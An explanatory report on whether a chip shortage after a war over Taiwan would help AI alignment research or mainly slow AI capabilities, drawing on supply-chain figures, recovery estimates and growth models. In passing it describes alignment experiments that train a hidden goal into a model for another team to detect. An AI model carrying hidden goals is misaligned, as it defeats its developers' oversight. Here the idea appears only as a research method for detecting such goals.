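# Whether an AI chip shortage after a Taiwan war would favor alignment or capabilities research

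## What is the claim, and what would make it true?

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced computer chips, including nearly all of those that train and run the leading AI systems. China claims the island and has never renounced the use of force to take it. A war there could cut off the supply of new AI chips for years. Some writers on AI risk argue that this would give people working on AI safety more time, because companies with fewer chips would take longer to build very powerful AI.

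A chip shortage would probably slow AI, but it is less clear whether it would favor safety research over capabilities research, because safety researchers run their experiments on the same chips as everyone else.

### Chips, compute and two kinds of research

Most of the dependence on Taiwan is on one company, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Its founder, Morris Chang, is quoted in Stratechery's *Chips and China* as saying that Taiwan had little strength in research, circuit design, sales or intellectual property, and at most a potential strength in manufacturing. So he set up a foundry, which makes chips to other firms' designs and sells none of its own. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, owns no chip factories (fabs) and relies on TSMC for its best products. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, describes this as sole-source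 dependence on Taiwan for high-end AI chips.

Those chips supply compute, the processing power that developers use to train, test and run AI systems. An August 2025 article in Lawfare lists compute with data and algorithms as one of the three building blocks of AI models. Training is the most obvious use. A developer feeds a model enormous amounts of data and adjusts billions of internal numbers, batch after batch, until the outputs improve. Research needs compute too. To test an idea for a better training method, a researcher usually trains two small models, one with the change and one without, then repeats the comparison at larger sizes to see whether the advantage holds. Most ideas fail, and a lab with little compute can test only a few. Running a finished model to answer users, which is called inference, also takes chips. Models now do some of the research themselves, so each better model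 speeds up work on the next. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats this feedback as the unusual feature of AI development.

A war over Taiwan would stop most new chips from reaching data centers, but it would not in itself switch off those already running there (the installed stock).

AI research can be roughly divided into capabilities research and alignment research. Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more, or to do the same with fewer resources. An example is a new model design that reaches the same test scores with half the compute. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and to detect when they do not. In one kind of alignment experiment, one team trains a hidden goal into a model, and a second team tries to identify it from the model's behavior and inner workings.

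Some work is both alignment and capabilities research. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers from a model, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the first model is then trained to give answers the second scores highly. Alignment researchers helped develop the method as a way to get systems to do what people want, but it also helped turn raw text predictors into assistants that people will pay for. In a shortage, a company or government might keep funding such work just because it is useful, and drop the hidden-goal experiments.

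### The argument for a forced pause

A forced pause is a slowdown in AI development that nobody chose, caused here by the loss of chip supply. Nobody seems to have written the definitive case for welcoming one. The argument appears in posts and comments on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two discussion sites popular with people who worry about AI risk.

The earliest piece is a 2022 Forum post on war in Taiwan and AI timelines (forecasts of when very advanced AI will arrive). It argues that if Taiwan's chip industry went down, the rest of the world could not quickly replace the factories, the specialized inputs or the engineers. A later LessWrong post, *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, repeats the Forum post's bleakest forecast, that world microprocessor output would fall to "early 2000s levels for perhaps 15 years". It also gives a much milder estimate,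 that other firms would take 20 months to catch up with TSMC. These estimates are so far apart that the premise of a long shortage is uncertain.

The LessWrong post argues that a war over Taiwan could easily start for long-standing reasons unrelated to AI, before either the Chinese or the American government takes the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) seriously. AI forecasters tend to assume instead that any such war would be about AI, for instance a Chinese blockade meant to stop an American lead. The post reports that around the turn of 2026, bettors on the prediction market Manifold put the chance of an invasion at about 22% by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. It adds that a conflict "would almost certainly slow down progress in AI" by disrupting access to compute.

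It does not claim that alignment research would benefit. In its darkest scenario, leaders recognize AGI's importance during the war and treat it as a weapon, with attacks on fabs and data centers, secret government projects and "little room for safety research". It also allows that the two sides might sabotage each other enough to delay AGI by a lot. It describes most of this as speculation and calls for proper modeling.

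The argument that delay improves safety appears in a Forum exchange about a different estimate. In *Formosa*, McGuire and Ottinger estimate that an invasion would raise the combined risk of an AI or biological catastrophe this century by about 0.6 percentage points, all of it from lost cooperation between the US and China. They get there by multiplying openly invented numbers: a starting risk of 10%, of which 40% is reducible, three quarters of that through international coordination, 65% of that dependent on the US and China, and a third of the cooperation lost after an invasion. Readers replied that the estimate left out the chip supply, which probably matters more than everything in it. One of them gave the naive argument that war would destroy the fabs and delay timelines by a couple of years, which would be good because it would leave more time for safety work. The same reader doubted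 that conclusion, since China might hold a larger share of high-end chips once the supply chain recovers, which would make the race closer, and left the net effect as an open question.

People who want to halt AI deliberately share part of this reasoning. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes alignment as a nascent field that has made little progress, and calls for a halt long enough for it to catch up. But the agreement it proposes involves locating existing AI chips, and a war would come with no such agreement. Chip owners could keep racing, and with new chips unavailable, they may feel more pressure to use every chip they have for whatever seems most urgent.

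The three objections to the hopeful argument start there. University and nonprofit safety groups own few chips and may lose their compute first. Armed forces may claim priority on the chips that remain. Governments may also steer any research that continues, including alignment research, toward military use.

The direct literature consists of forum posts and comments, so it settles none of this. *Open questions on a Chinese invasion of Taiwan*, another Forum post, lists eight questions, including several about the pace of AI after the loss of the fabs but none about safety research. A small play-money prediction market, *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?*, stood at 18% in December 2025. Its traders therefore expected the loss of chips to outweigh a boost from military research, but they were betting only on the pace of AI progress.

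The nearest thing to a calculation is *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). It takes its numbers from *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario with one ending in which the leading American company is far enough ahead of its Chinese rival to slow down for safety. The simulation cuts that company's intake of new chips by a factor of 12 to 18 after an invasion, adds the compute of its domestic competitors, and calculates how long its lead lasts. If China also steals a key model, the lead is three to eight months, depending on the invasion date, and a slowdown for safety becomes unlikely or risky. This toy model measures the lead but does not quantify alignment work.

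### A test with four conditions

"More time for safety" is an ambiguous phrase. A month in which alignment researchers have hardly any compute may produce less than a week in which they have plenty. The better test is whether the shortage increases the alignment work done before AI reaches a given level of capability. Write $T$ for the months until AI reaches that level and $a$ for the average alignment work per month. The total is

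$$W = a \times T.$$

A shortage raises $T$ and probably lowers $a$. If it doubles the time and monthly alignment work falls by 40%, total alignment work still rises by 20%. If monthly work falls by 60% instead, the total drops by 20%.

Some recent theoretical papers on the pacing of AI development take the question a little further, though they study how fast developers should choose to go. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) splits a company's compute among capability research, safety research and customers. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses the same split and assumes that the pace of capability progress rises with the square root of research compute, so four times the compute only doubles the pace. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) takes its baseline from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*. In that baseline,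 half of the compute goes to capability research and 5 percent to safety, and it takes 18 months to get from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every domain. Total compute doubles every six months during that period, so research capacity (the square root) doubles every twelve.

Now freeze compute at the start of that stretch, as a complete loss of new chips would, and leave the shares alone. The company still has to accumulate the same amount of research capacity, and at the starting rate that takes

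$$\frac{2^{1.5}-1}{\ln 2/12} \approx 32 \text{ months}$$

instead of 18. What this does for alignment depends on how heavily alignment leans on compute. If it needs only researchers' time, about 76% more of it gets done before the end point. If its output rises with the square root of compute, just as capability research does, the amount done is exactly what it would have been without the war, because the two slow down in step. If its output is proportional to compute, it falls by about half. All three figures are arithmetic from the model's equations and inherit a very rough calibration. Still, the square-root case is instructive: the most advanced AI arrives more than a year late and alignment gains nothing.

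So the hopeful argument needs four things to be true.

1. Capabilities slow. This looks like the safest of the four. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) derives a simple rule for the length of task that AI systems can complete: halve the growth rate of compute and the growth rate of task length halves as well. The rule assumes away a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own methods so fast that they hardly need new chips. In the role-playing exercises that *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes, a Chinese seizure of TSMC's plants set Western AI companies back significantly, although a game reflects what its players and facilitators already believe.

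2. Alignment slows less. On the arithmetic just given, alignment research has to depend less on compute than capabilities research does. That may be true of work done mostly with pen and paper or on small models. It is much less likely to be true of automated alignment research, in which AI systems do the work and which *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* names as a key focus of Anthropic's alignment team.

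3. Alignment keeps its compute and its purpose. The calculation held the safety share at 5 percent. In a real shortage someone decides that share every month, and, as *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* points out, compute spent on safety is compute that a company cannot use to serve customers or advance the frontier. All three objections bear on this condition: researchers can lose their chips to richer buyers or to the military, or keep the chips and find themselves working on something else.

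4. The gain survives the return of supply. Fabs outside Taiwan would expand eventually, and methods devised during the lean years would then run on far more compute. Fresh compute wears away a delay. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, a company that halves its capability research finishes 4.1 months late if compute keeps growing and 7.5 months late if it does not. A closer race between the US and China at the end of the shortage could use up the gain as well.

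Even if the claim passes the test, the war might not be good for AI safety overall, and it would still harm the people caught in it. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, slower progress means that a company reaches each capability level with more safety knowledge but also spends more months at that level, and the hazards add up over time.

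## How many AI chips would a war over Taiwan remove, and for how long?

Nearly every advanced AI chip passes through Taiwan before it reaches a data center, so a war there would stop most new supply within months. How long the stoppage lasts depends on what happens to the factories and the engineers who run them. It might last about a year under a blockade, but could last much of a decade if both the factories and the engineers were lost.

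### How an AI chip gets made

An AI chip starts as a design, usually an American one. Nvidia and AMD design chips for sale, and some AI companies now design their own, such as Jalapeño, which OpenAI developed with Broadcom. A factory called a fab then prints the design in layers onto a silicon disc called a wafer, using lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML that project the circuit patterns with light. TSMC owns the fabs that make nearly all leading AI chips, including Jalapeño. The whole process takes four to six months and more than 500 stages, and no single country can do all of it, according to *Mapping the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

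Published figures for Taiwan's share of advanced chips differ widely. The Straits Times' *The chips chokehold that could end the AI investment boom* (April 2026) puts Taiwan's share of leading-edge chips above 90%, and Mint gives the same figure for TSMC alone. Insurance Journal (2026) gives Taiwan 62% of the most advanced logic chips (processors, as opposed to memory) and TSMC 70% of the world's foundry revenue. The figures probably differ because the sources define "advanced" differently. In 2021, BCG's *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain* counted chips more advanced than 10 nanometers, a label for a generation of manufacturing technology, and found that only Taiwan (92%) and South Korea (8%) made them. Other producers have since started making them too. The higher figure is the better guide for AI chips, since Lawfare traced virtually all the chips behind the leading models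 to Taiwan.

The processor also needs memory, which comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Micron also makes memory in Taiwan, where an earthquake once shut two of its fabs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Industry study details semiconductor industry globalization problem*. If one part is missing at this stage, the parts already made can go unused. In 2026 TSMC was holding about $1 billion worth of finished iPhone processors because Apple could not get enough memory, according to TechSpot's *Tsmc articles*.

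Advanced packaging then joins processor and memory into one working chip, with connections dense enough to move data between them very quickly. In 2023, packaging rather than fabrication limited the supply of AI chips. TechPowerUp reported that TSMC could meet only about 80% of its customers' packaging needs and expected to take a year and a half to expand capacity. Suppliers then build the packaged chips into servers, also largely in Taiwan. Nvidia's new Vera Rubin system relies on 150 partners there, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*.

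### What factories elsewhere could replace

TSMC's Arizona site is the most direct substitute for its fabs in Taiwan. By July 2026, one fab there was making advanced chips and three more were under construction, according to In Business Phoenix's *TSMC-Amkor Deal Connects More of Arizona’s Chip Supply Chain*. But wafers must be packaged before they become usable AI chips, and Nvidia's first AI wafer from Arizona had to go back to Taiwan for that step, according to Jacobs in *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical*.

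That gap should narrow in a few years. Amkor, an American packaging company working with TSMC, plans to start production nearby in early 2028, according to 3DTested's *Amkor breaks ground on Arizona advanced packaging campus*. TrendForce expects TSMC's own first packaging plant in Arizona by 2029. TSMC also keeps adding packaging capacity in Taiwan, including a new site at Chiayi with output from 2026, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Speeds Advanced Packaging* (2025). If war came in 2027, many wafers made in Arizona could not be packaged unless firms elsewhere in Asia took the work.

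Samsung and Intel could replace some of the fabrication. Samsung is spending about $45 billion on two factories in Texas, and Intel is expanding in Arizona. Jacobs says all the American projects would raise US capacity by roughly half by 2030 but leave the country with only about 10% of world output across all types of chips. For chips below 10 nanometers, *Taiwanese research firm says TSMC will maintain foundry lead*, in Tom's Hardware, cites an industry projection that the US will have a 28% share in 2032 and Taiwan 47%, so even then a war would remove almost half of the supply.

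A customer also can't simply send its TSMC design to Samsung. Each company's process has its own rules, so engineers would have to redo much of the layout before a rival could make the chip. There is also no idle capacity to fill the order. In Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, TSMC's chief executive C.C. Wei blames the existing AI shortage on a lack of chips, not of electric power. No government keeps an emergency reserve of chips comparable to the oil reserves from which the International Energy Agency released 400 million barrels when war closed the Strait of Hormuz in 2026.

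### Blockade, damage and destruction

A blockade would leave the fabs intact but cut off their supplies. Taiwan imports most of its energy, about 35% of it from liquefied natural gas, and fabs need steady power and imported gases such as helium. The Hormuz closure gave Taiwan a mild version of this problem, since Qatar produces 30% of the world's helium. Some Taiwanese companies switched to more expensive American helium, and a fund manager quoted in Mint thought the industry could cope for months, partly by making AI chips ahead of phone and computer chips. A blockade would stop the American helium too. Taiwan had at least three months of oil in storage, which gives a rough idea of how long it could last.

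Once a blockade ended, production could restart with the same machines and staff. If power cuts had ruined every wafer in process, refilling the production line would take another four to six months. A six-month blockade would then remove ten to twelve months of chip production. This estimate simply adds the two periods, but it is probably about right for a blockade without bombing. This may also be the more likely kind of crisis. Eyck Freymann of the Hoover Institution argues in the same article that recent American military operations have made Beijing more inclined to pressure Taiwan by means short of war.

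Damage to the fabs would take longer to repair. In a 2023 study for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, Yadav and Reason doubt that Taiwan would demolish its fabs to keep China from taking over its chip industry. They think selective sabotage is more plausible, such as contaminating the optics of lithography machines or spoiling the photomasks, the patterned plates that carry the chip design. Engineers might do this on their own, whatever the government decided.

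Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that new ASML equipment takes 12 to 18 months to arrive and that a major fab upgrade takes about two years, including installation and tuning. These are peacetime figures for one customer's order. Yadav and Reason report that TSMC owns half of the world's ASML machines, so the wait would be much longer if many of them needed replacing at once.

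In the worst case, the industry would lose both TSMC's fabs and the people who run them. TSMC's engineers learned much of what they know on the job and could not easily write it down. Yadav and Reason discuss evacuating a crucial few of the company's roughly 73,000 staff to Japan or South Korea. This would work only if Taiwan held out long enough, and the evacuees might never return.

TSMC has found it hard to move its methods abroad, even with all its experts available and willing to help. SemiAnalysis' *TSMC Overseas Fabs* reports that WaferTech, the company's earlier American venture, took four years to operate normally, and that its profit margins stayed 20 to 25% below those in Taiwan on identical products.

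### Why recovery estimates run from 20 months to 15 years

The estimates look contradictory mostly because they measure different things.

| Estimate | What it measures | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| About 20 months | Time for rival firms to catch up with TSMC | *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* |
| About 2 years | Major upgrade of an existing fab | Epoch AI |
| 4–5 years | One new leading-edge fab, from plan to output | Epoch AI |
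| About 15 years | World chip output stuck at early-2000s levels | A 2022 forecast quoted in *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* |

The 20-month figure is a plausible estimate of the technology gap. Verdict reported that in 2023 the head of Samsung's chip division admitted its foundry technology was one or two years behind TSMC's. But even if Samsung matched TSMC's best process tomorrow, it would still have only its own fabs, which could not replace the lost chip volume that matters to AI developers.

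The four-to-five-year estimate is for building a fab from nothing. Construction takes roughly three years, based on TSMC's Arizona plant, and the rest is mostly permits and preparation. A government could waive the permits in an emergency, which might bring the total closer to three years. But several countries would be building at once and competing for the same lithography machines and experienced engineers. The US-Taiwan Business Council's *U.S., Taiwan, and Semiconductors* calls replacing Taiwan's chips "nearly impossible", even over several years.

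A 15-year setback would require nearly everything to go wrong at once and little new capacity to be added elsewhere. The 15-year forecast also predates the Arizona fab's first chips. Tom's Hardware's *Semiconductor analyst theorizes that China wants to destroy TSMC* describes a scenario with a similar setback of 15 to 20 years, but the analyst gets there only by assuming that the war also devastates South Korea, which would remove Samsung's home fabs and much of the world's memory production.

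Fifteen years looks too long for AI chips. Their buyers can outbid phone makers for whatever advanced capacity survives, so AI chips should recover sooner than chips in general. If Taiwan's fabs were destroyed but South Korea's were not, a reasonable guess is that supply would be very low for two or three years, then partly recover as new American fabs and packaging plants opened. It might return to its prewar level sometime after the fifth year. These estimates are a judgment based on the lead times above, and nobody seems to have modeled the recovery properly.

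### What China could still make

China's own fabs would probably fare better in a war than Taiwan's. A blockade would make supplies harder to get, but *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* points out that stopping Chinese production would be hard without bombing the mainland.

These fabs make less advanced chips than TSMC does. In 2023 Yadav and Reason judged that SMIC, China's largest foundry, was several generations behind TSMC and could reach 7 nanometers at best. They thought China could still train advanced models on such chips, at up to 20 times the cost. Chinese fabs have had three years to improve since then, and Beijing seems to be planning to rely on them. In September 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations reported that regulators were considering banning firms such as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from using overseas foundries, including TSMC, to make their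 advanced chips.

Capturing TSMC would give China fewer chips than it might seem, because the machines need constant attention from skilled technicians, as well as parts and materials from countries that would probably stop supplying them. Taiwan's intelligence chief once compared TSMC to a golden hen that would lay no golden eggs for China.

The US and China would both lose Taiwan's output, and China would lose American chips too, since Washington would almost certainly end sales and crack down on smuggling. The US would still have TSMC's Arizona fab, Intel and a much larger stock of installed chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Even if China owned all of the other 29%, which it does not, it would have to add more than 40% of the present world total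 to match those five companies. China could not do that in a year or two with chips well behind TSMC's, but it might if American production stayed low for a decade.

The end of the war could also change the balance. If the fabs survived, negotiators might bargain over Taiwan's output, and Washington might loosen its export controls or accept Chinese access to TSMC as part of a settlement. An American government that expected little from advanced AI might not consider this a large concession.

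### A halt in growth before a loss of chips

All of this concerns new chips. The installed stock would keep running, though governments might claim part of it.

Analysts usually count installed AI chips in H100-equivalents, after the Nvidia chip that was the most common in 2023 and 2024. A chip that does twice as many basic operations per second as an H100 counts as two. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million. Running them all takes over 10 gigawatts, which is about twice New York City's consumption according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The total grew about 3.3-fold a year from 2022, or doubled every seven months, according to *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026). Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates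 that it tripled in 2025.

How fast chips wear out is less certain. Epoch AI puts their typical lifespan at three to six years. *AI Chip Sales*, the Epoch AI database behind these totals, does not subtract retired chips, because the stock is growing so fast that retirements hardly matter now, though they would in a war.

This simplified example uses round numbers to show the order in which things would happen. Suppose the world's stock of AI compute doubled over the past year, from 50 units to 100. War then cuts new supply from 50 units a year to 5, and 5 units a year fail.

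| Units of compute | War begins | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No war, stock keeps doubling | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
| War: 5 arrive, 5 fail each year | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| War: 20 arrive, 5 fail each year | 100 | 115 | 130 | 145 |
| War: 5 arrive, every chip fails at age four | 100 | 98 | 90 | 68 |

In the basic case, nobody has less compute than when the war began, but after three years the world has an eighth of what it would otherwise have had. Quadrupling the wartime supply to 20 units a year barely changes this, because almost all of the loss is growth that never happened. At first, a company that had planned on twice as many chips next year would have to cancel projects but could continue its existing work.

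The no-war row could be too low or too high. It assumes that the stock doubles each year, which is slower than the recent pace. If the stock tripled each year, it would reach 2,700 units by the third year. But Epoch AI expects growth to slow even without a war, because bigger expansions take longer to build. Each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds roughly a year between planning and use. Some chips in Epoch's totals have been delivered but not yet switched on, so the number in use could keep rising for a while after a war stopped deliveries.

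The bottom row shows what happens if every chip wears out after four years. When a stock doubles every year, more than half of it is under a year old, so few chips wear out in the first year of the war. Losses then grow as the larger, more recent batches age, and only 20 units are left by the end of the fourth year. Real chips do not all fail at the same age, and companies often retire working ones because newer models are cheaper to run. In a shortage, they would keep old chips running and strip broken servers for parts, so the actual decline would be more gradual. But a new fab takes four or five years, and in a long war much of the existing stock could wear out before replacements arrived.

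## How far would progress in AI capabilities slow down?

In the first years of a war, AI developers would keep most of their chips and mainly lose the growth they had planned. The slowdown in AI progress would depend on how much recent progress came from adding chips and how much more developers could get from the chips they already had.

### Why progress follows compute

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, most directly models how slower growth in compute would affect AI progress. It measures capability by time horizon, the length of task (in a skilled person's working time) that an AI system completes at a given success rate. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures time horizons mainly on software tasks. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon at 50% success doubled about every seven months, while the compute that developers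 used for research and training also grew exponentially.

The model links the two trends with two equations. The first is

$$Y = F(A \times C),$$

where $Y$ is the time horizon, $C$ is training compute and $A$ is algorithmic efficiency. Doubling $A$ helps as much as doubling the training compute. The second equation describes how $A$ improves:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta} E^{\lambda}.$$

Here $E$ is the compute that researchers use for experiments, $\lambda$ sets how much additional experiments help, and $\beta$ sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Economists use the same kind of equation for research in general, usually with the number of researchers in place of $E$.

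If compute grows at a steady rate, algorithmic progress eventually settles at a steady rate too, equal to $\lambda/\beta$ times the growth rate of experimental compute. Chips, algorithms and time horizons then all improve in proportion to compute growth, so halving compute growth halves the growth of time horizons.

The growth rates here are logarithmic. Suppose compute triples every year and horizons double every four months. If a shortage cuts compute growth to a third, compute would take three years to triple (growing about 44% a year) and horizons would take 12 months to double.

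The paper tested the first equation on two families of openly available models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developer used nearly the same methods at every size, so differences in horizon should come mostly from compute. On logarithmic scales, the points fell close to straight lines with similar slopes across about four orders of magnitude of compute. Ten times the compute gave roughly 2.8 times the horizon. A single slope explained 91% of the variation, or 95% after a correction for models trained with an inefficient balance of size and data.

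This is decent evidence for the first equation, though most of the horizons were inferred from other benchmarks and the lines flatten a little at the top. It doesn't test the second equation's assumption that experimental compute is what limits algorithmic progress, which matters more in a war.

One projection of the delays uses OpenAI's forecast of its spending, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Systems that can do month-long tasks half the time then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens after compute growth has slowed. If the flattening at the top is real, the delays are longer, and systems that can do week-long tasks at 50% reliability arrive seven years late instead of two.

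Those dates are already outdated. In 2026, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute both estimated that horizons were doubling about every four months, so the rule is more useful than the forecast. But the faster pace also casts doubt on the rule, because compute growth did not speed up to match. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI, which is close to the longer trend in training compute. New training methods or AI help with research may explain the difference, and in either case the rule probably ties progress too tightly to chips.

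### If compute stops growing altogether

The rule gives zero growth when compute is flat, but progress would not stop on the day the chips stopped arriving. For simplicity, the rule assumes that algorithmic progress has already settled at its long-run rate, which takes months when compute is growing fast but much longer when it is not.

The second equation gives a more sensible answer. With $E$ fixed, researchers still run as many experiments as before and still find improvements, but each one is harder to find than the last. If $g_0$ is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency when compute stops growing, then after $t$ years it is

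$$g(t) = \frac{g_0}{1 + \beta g_0 t}.$$

So progress drops at once, because developers lose the part that came from bigger training runs, and then keeps slowing.

The table's example starts with horizons that double every four months and algorithmic efficiency that rises 3.5-fold a year. The 3.5-fold figure is the paper's estimate, with a very wide margin of about 2-fold to 37-fold. The paper also uses an estimate of 0.95 for OpenAI's $\lambda/\beta$, which means that chips and algorithms contribute about equally. There is no separate estimate of $\beta$, so the example sets it to 1.

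| Years after compute stops growing | Algorithmic efficiency if compute had kept growing | Algorithmic efficiency with flat compute | Months for horizons to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 2.3 | 19 |
| 2 | 12 | 3.5 | 29 |
| 3 | 43 | 4.8 | 39 |

With $\beta$ at 0.5, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows more slowly, and efficiency reaches about 8 after three years instead of 4.8, which is still far below 43.

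The slowdown could be sharper than this if the best new methods help only in very large training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites estimates that algorithmic progress in the first stage of training has been about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. In the extreme case the paper describes, better algorithms bring no gains until training compute catches up, and capabilities eventually stop improving.

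They also suggest a reason for more optimism about progress. Researchers may have found methods that suit huge training runs because they expected to be able to do them. A long shortage would reward methods that make better use of limited compute, and academic labs already work this way to some extent. How much this could help depends on whether improvements found on small models carry over to large ones. Josephson, in a guest post for Epoch AI, calls this question a key crux in the debate over AI systems that improve themselves.

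### Moving existing chips into research

A developer could also move chips from serving customers to research and training. The benefit would be limited, because leading developers already use most of their compute for research and training.

OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, according to press reports that Epoch AI collected, and roughly $5 billion on research and development compute, by Epoch's own estimate. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Of this, $2.38 billion went on serving paying customers and at most $640 million on free access, which leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use.

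If Anthropic had cut off every user, its research and training compute would have risen by about half. If compute grows fourfold a year, that is less than four months of growth, and the company can do it only once. It would also have given up $16.3 billion in revenue over those six months. Anthropic runs all its compute as one shared pool, so shifting some of it from users to research would be technically easy, but the company will not shift all of it because it needs revenue to pay its staff and landlords.

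AI companies have more room to shift compute within research itself. Epoch AI estimates that only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into the final training runs of the models it released. The rest went into experiments, generating training data and other research. A company with that split could raise the share to 50% and train a model with five times the compute on the same chips. But it would have to cut its other research almost in half, which would slow the improvements it needs for the model after that.

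Combining several companies' chips would add more. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, Anthropic probably over 1 million, and Elon Musk's xAI 600,000 to 700,000, according to Epoch AI. Together they had about twice OpenAI's compute. With the AI labs of Google and Meta, the total was less than half of the equivalent of roughly 16 million H100s in operation worldwide. A single developer with that combined compute would have had perhaps four or five times as much as OpenAI, equal to a little more than a year of growth.

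The world's other chips run cloud services, smaller companies' models and the systems that choose ads and social media posts. A government could claim some of these chips too, but they are a shrinking share of the total because OpenAI and Anthropic have been expanding faster than the industry overall.

Companies already pool some of their compute without government involvement. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, rents Anthropic an entire data center of about 300,000 H100-equivalents and part of a second one for up to $15 billion a year. Epoch AI reports that SpaceX also rents capacity to Google. In a war, owners might prefer to keep their chips. Anthropic depends on Amazon, Google and Microsoft for much of its compute, and all three develop rival models. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that these suppliers' interests may not fully match its own, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's $518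 billion AI buildout*. Compute could therefore end up concentrated in the companies that own data centers, whether or not they have the best researchers.

### Could AI systems do the research instead?

So far, this analysis has treated compute for experiments as the only input to research. If researchers' time matters too, AI systems that do researchers' work could make up for some of the missing chips. When the model includes growth in human staff, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45%, only slightly less than the 50% without it. But AI systems could add far more labor than hiring can.

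Economists call two inputs substitutes if more of one can make up for less of the other, and complements if each is of little use without the other. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates which applies to research labor and compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The two are substitutes in one version of the estimate, but strong complements in another that accounts for experiments getting bigger as the best models do. The data are not enough to tell which version is right, because useful experiments may not need to be nearly as big as the best models.

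Ho and Whitfill reach a more pessimistic estimate in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. When they allow for compute as a bottleneck, their estimate of the returns to AI-led software research falls by about a factor of three, to below the level at which that research could sustain itself. They do not put much trust in the data, and propose, among other things, giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing the results.

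In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Tom Davidson argues against Epoch AI, which had claimed that if experiments and insight are complements, software-driven acceleration would last only until compute ran short. Epoch based this partly on other industries, where complements are common, and said there was no good estimate for AI research. Evidence from other industries is a weak basis for predicting what AI researchers could do with a fixed number of chips.

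Cunningham and colleagues take a more useful approach by asking how much more productive AI has made AI research. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. By their rough calibration, research would speed up on fixed chips and staff if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by more than 15%. At exactly 15%, algorithmic progress would continue at its old pace, and a war would remove only the progress from larger training runs.

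The current return per point appears to be below the threshold. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude, the company's AI model, made them about four times as productive. Claude's score had risen by 16 points since February 2025, when its effect on engineers' productivity was not clearly above zero. That works out to a gain of about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but also that the return per point has been rising and may soon pass the threshold. A forecast for a war in 2028 should therefore not rely too heavily on the 9% figure.

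AIs that do research also need chips. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. After a chip cutoff, OpenAI could run more AI coders only by running fewer experiments or by diverting chips from serving customers.

Running AI agents for longer may not help much. METR set agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their gains leveled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while human contributors' returns fell much more slowly. The agents' result comes from a single run on one task, so it is weak evidence about research in general.

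Better judgment about which experiments to run would be more valuable in a shortage. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the group behind *AI 2027*, calls this research taste. In its model, automated coding helps less as experiments run short of compute, while better taste gets more out of every experiment. Anthropic has compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. Anthropic ran this test itself, but the result suggests AI is improving at research work that saves compute.

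It is uncertain how far progress would slow. In some of the AI Futures simulations, superintelligence arrives within months of AI taking over all AI research. In others, progress stalls until developers get more compute. The model also leaves out a shift toward research that needs less compute. One of its authors thinks this shift could speed up progress.

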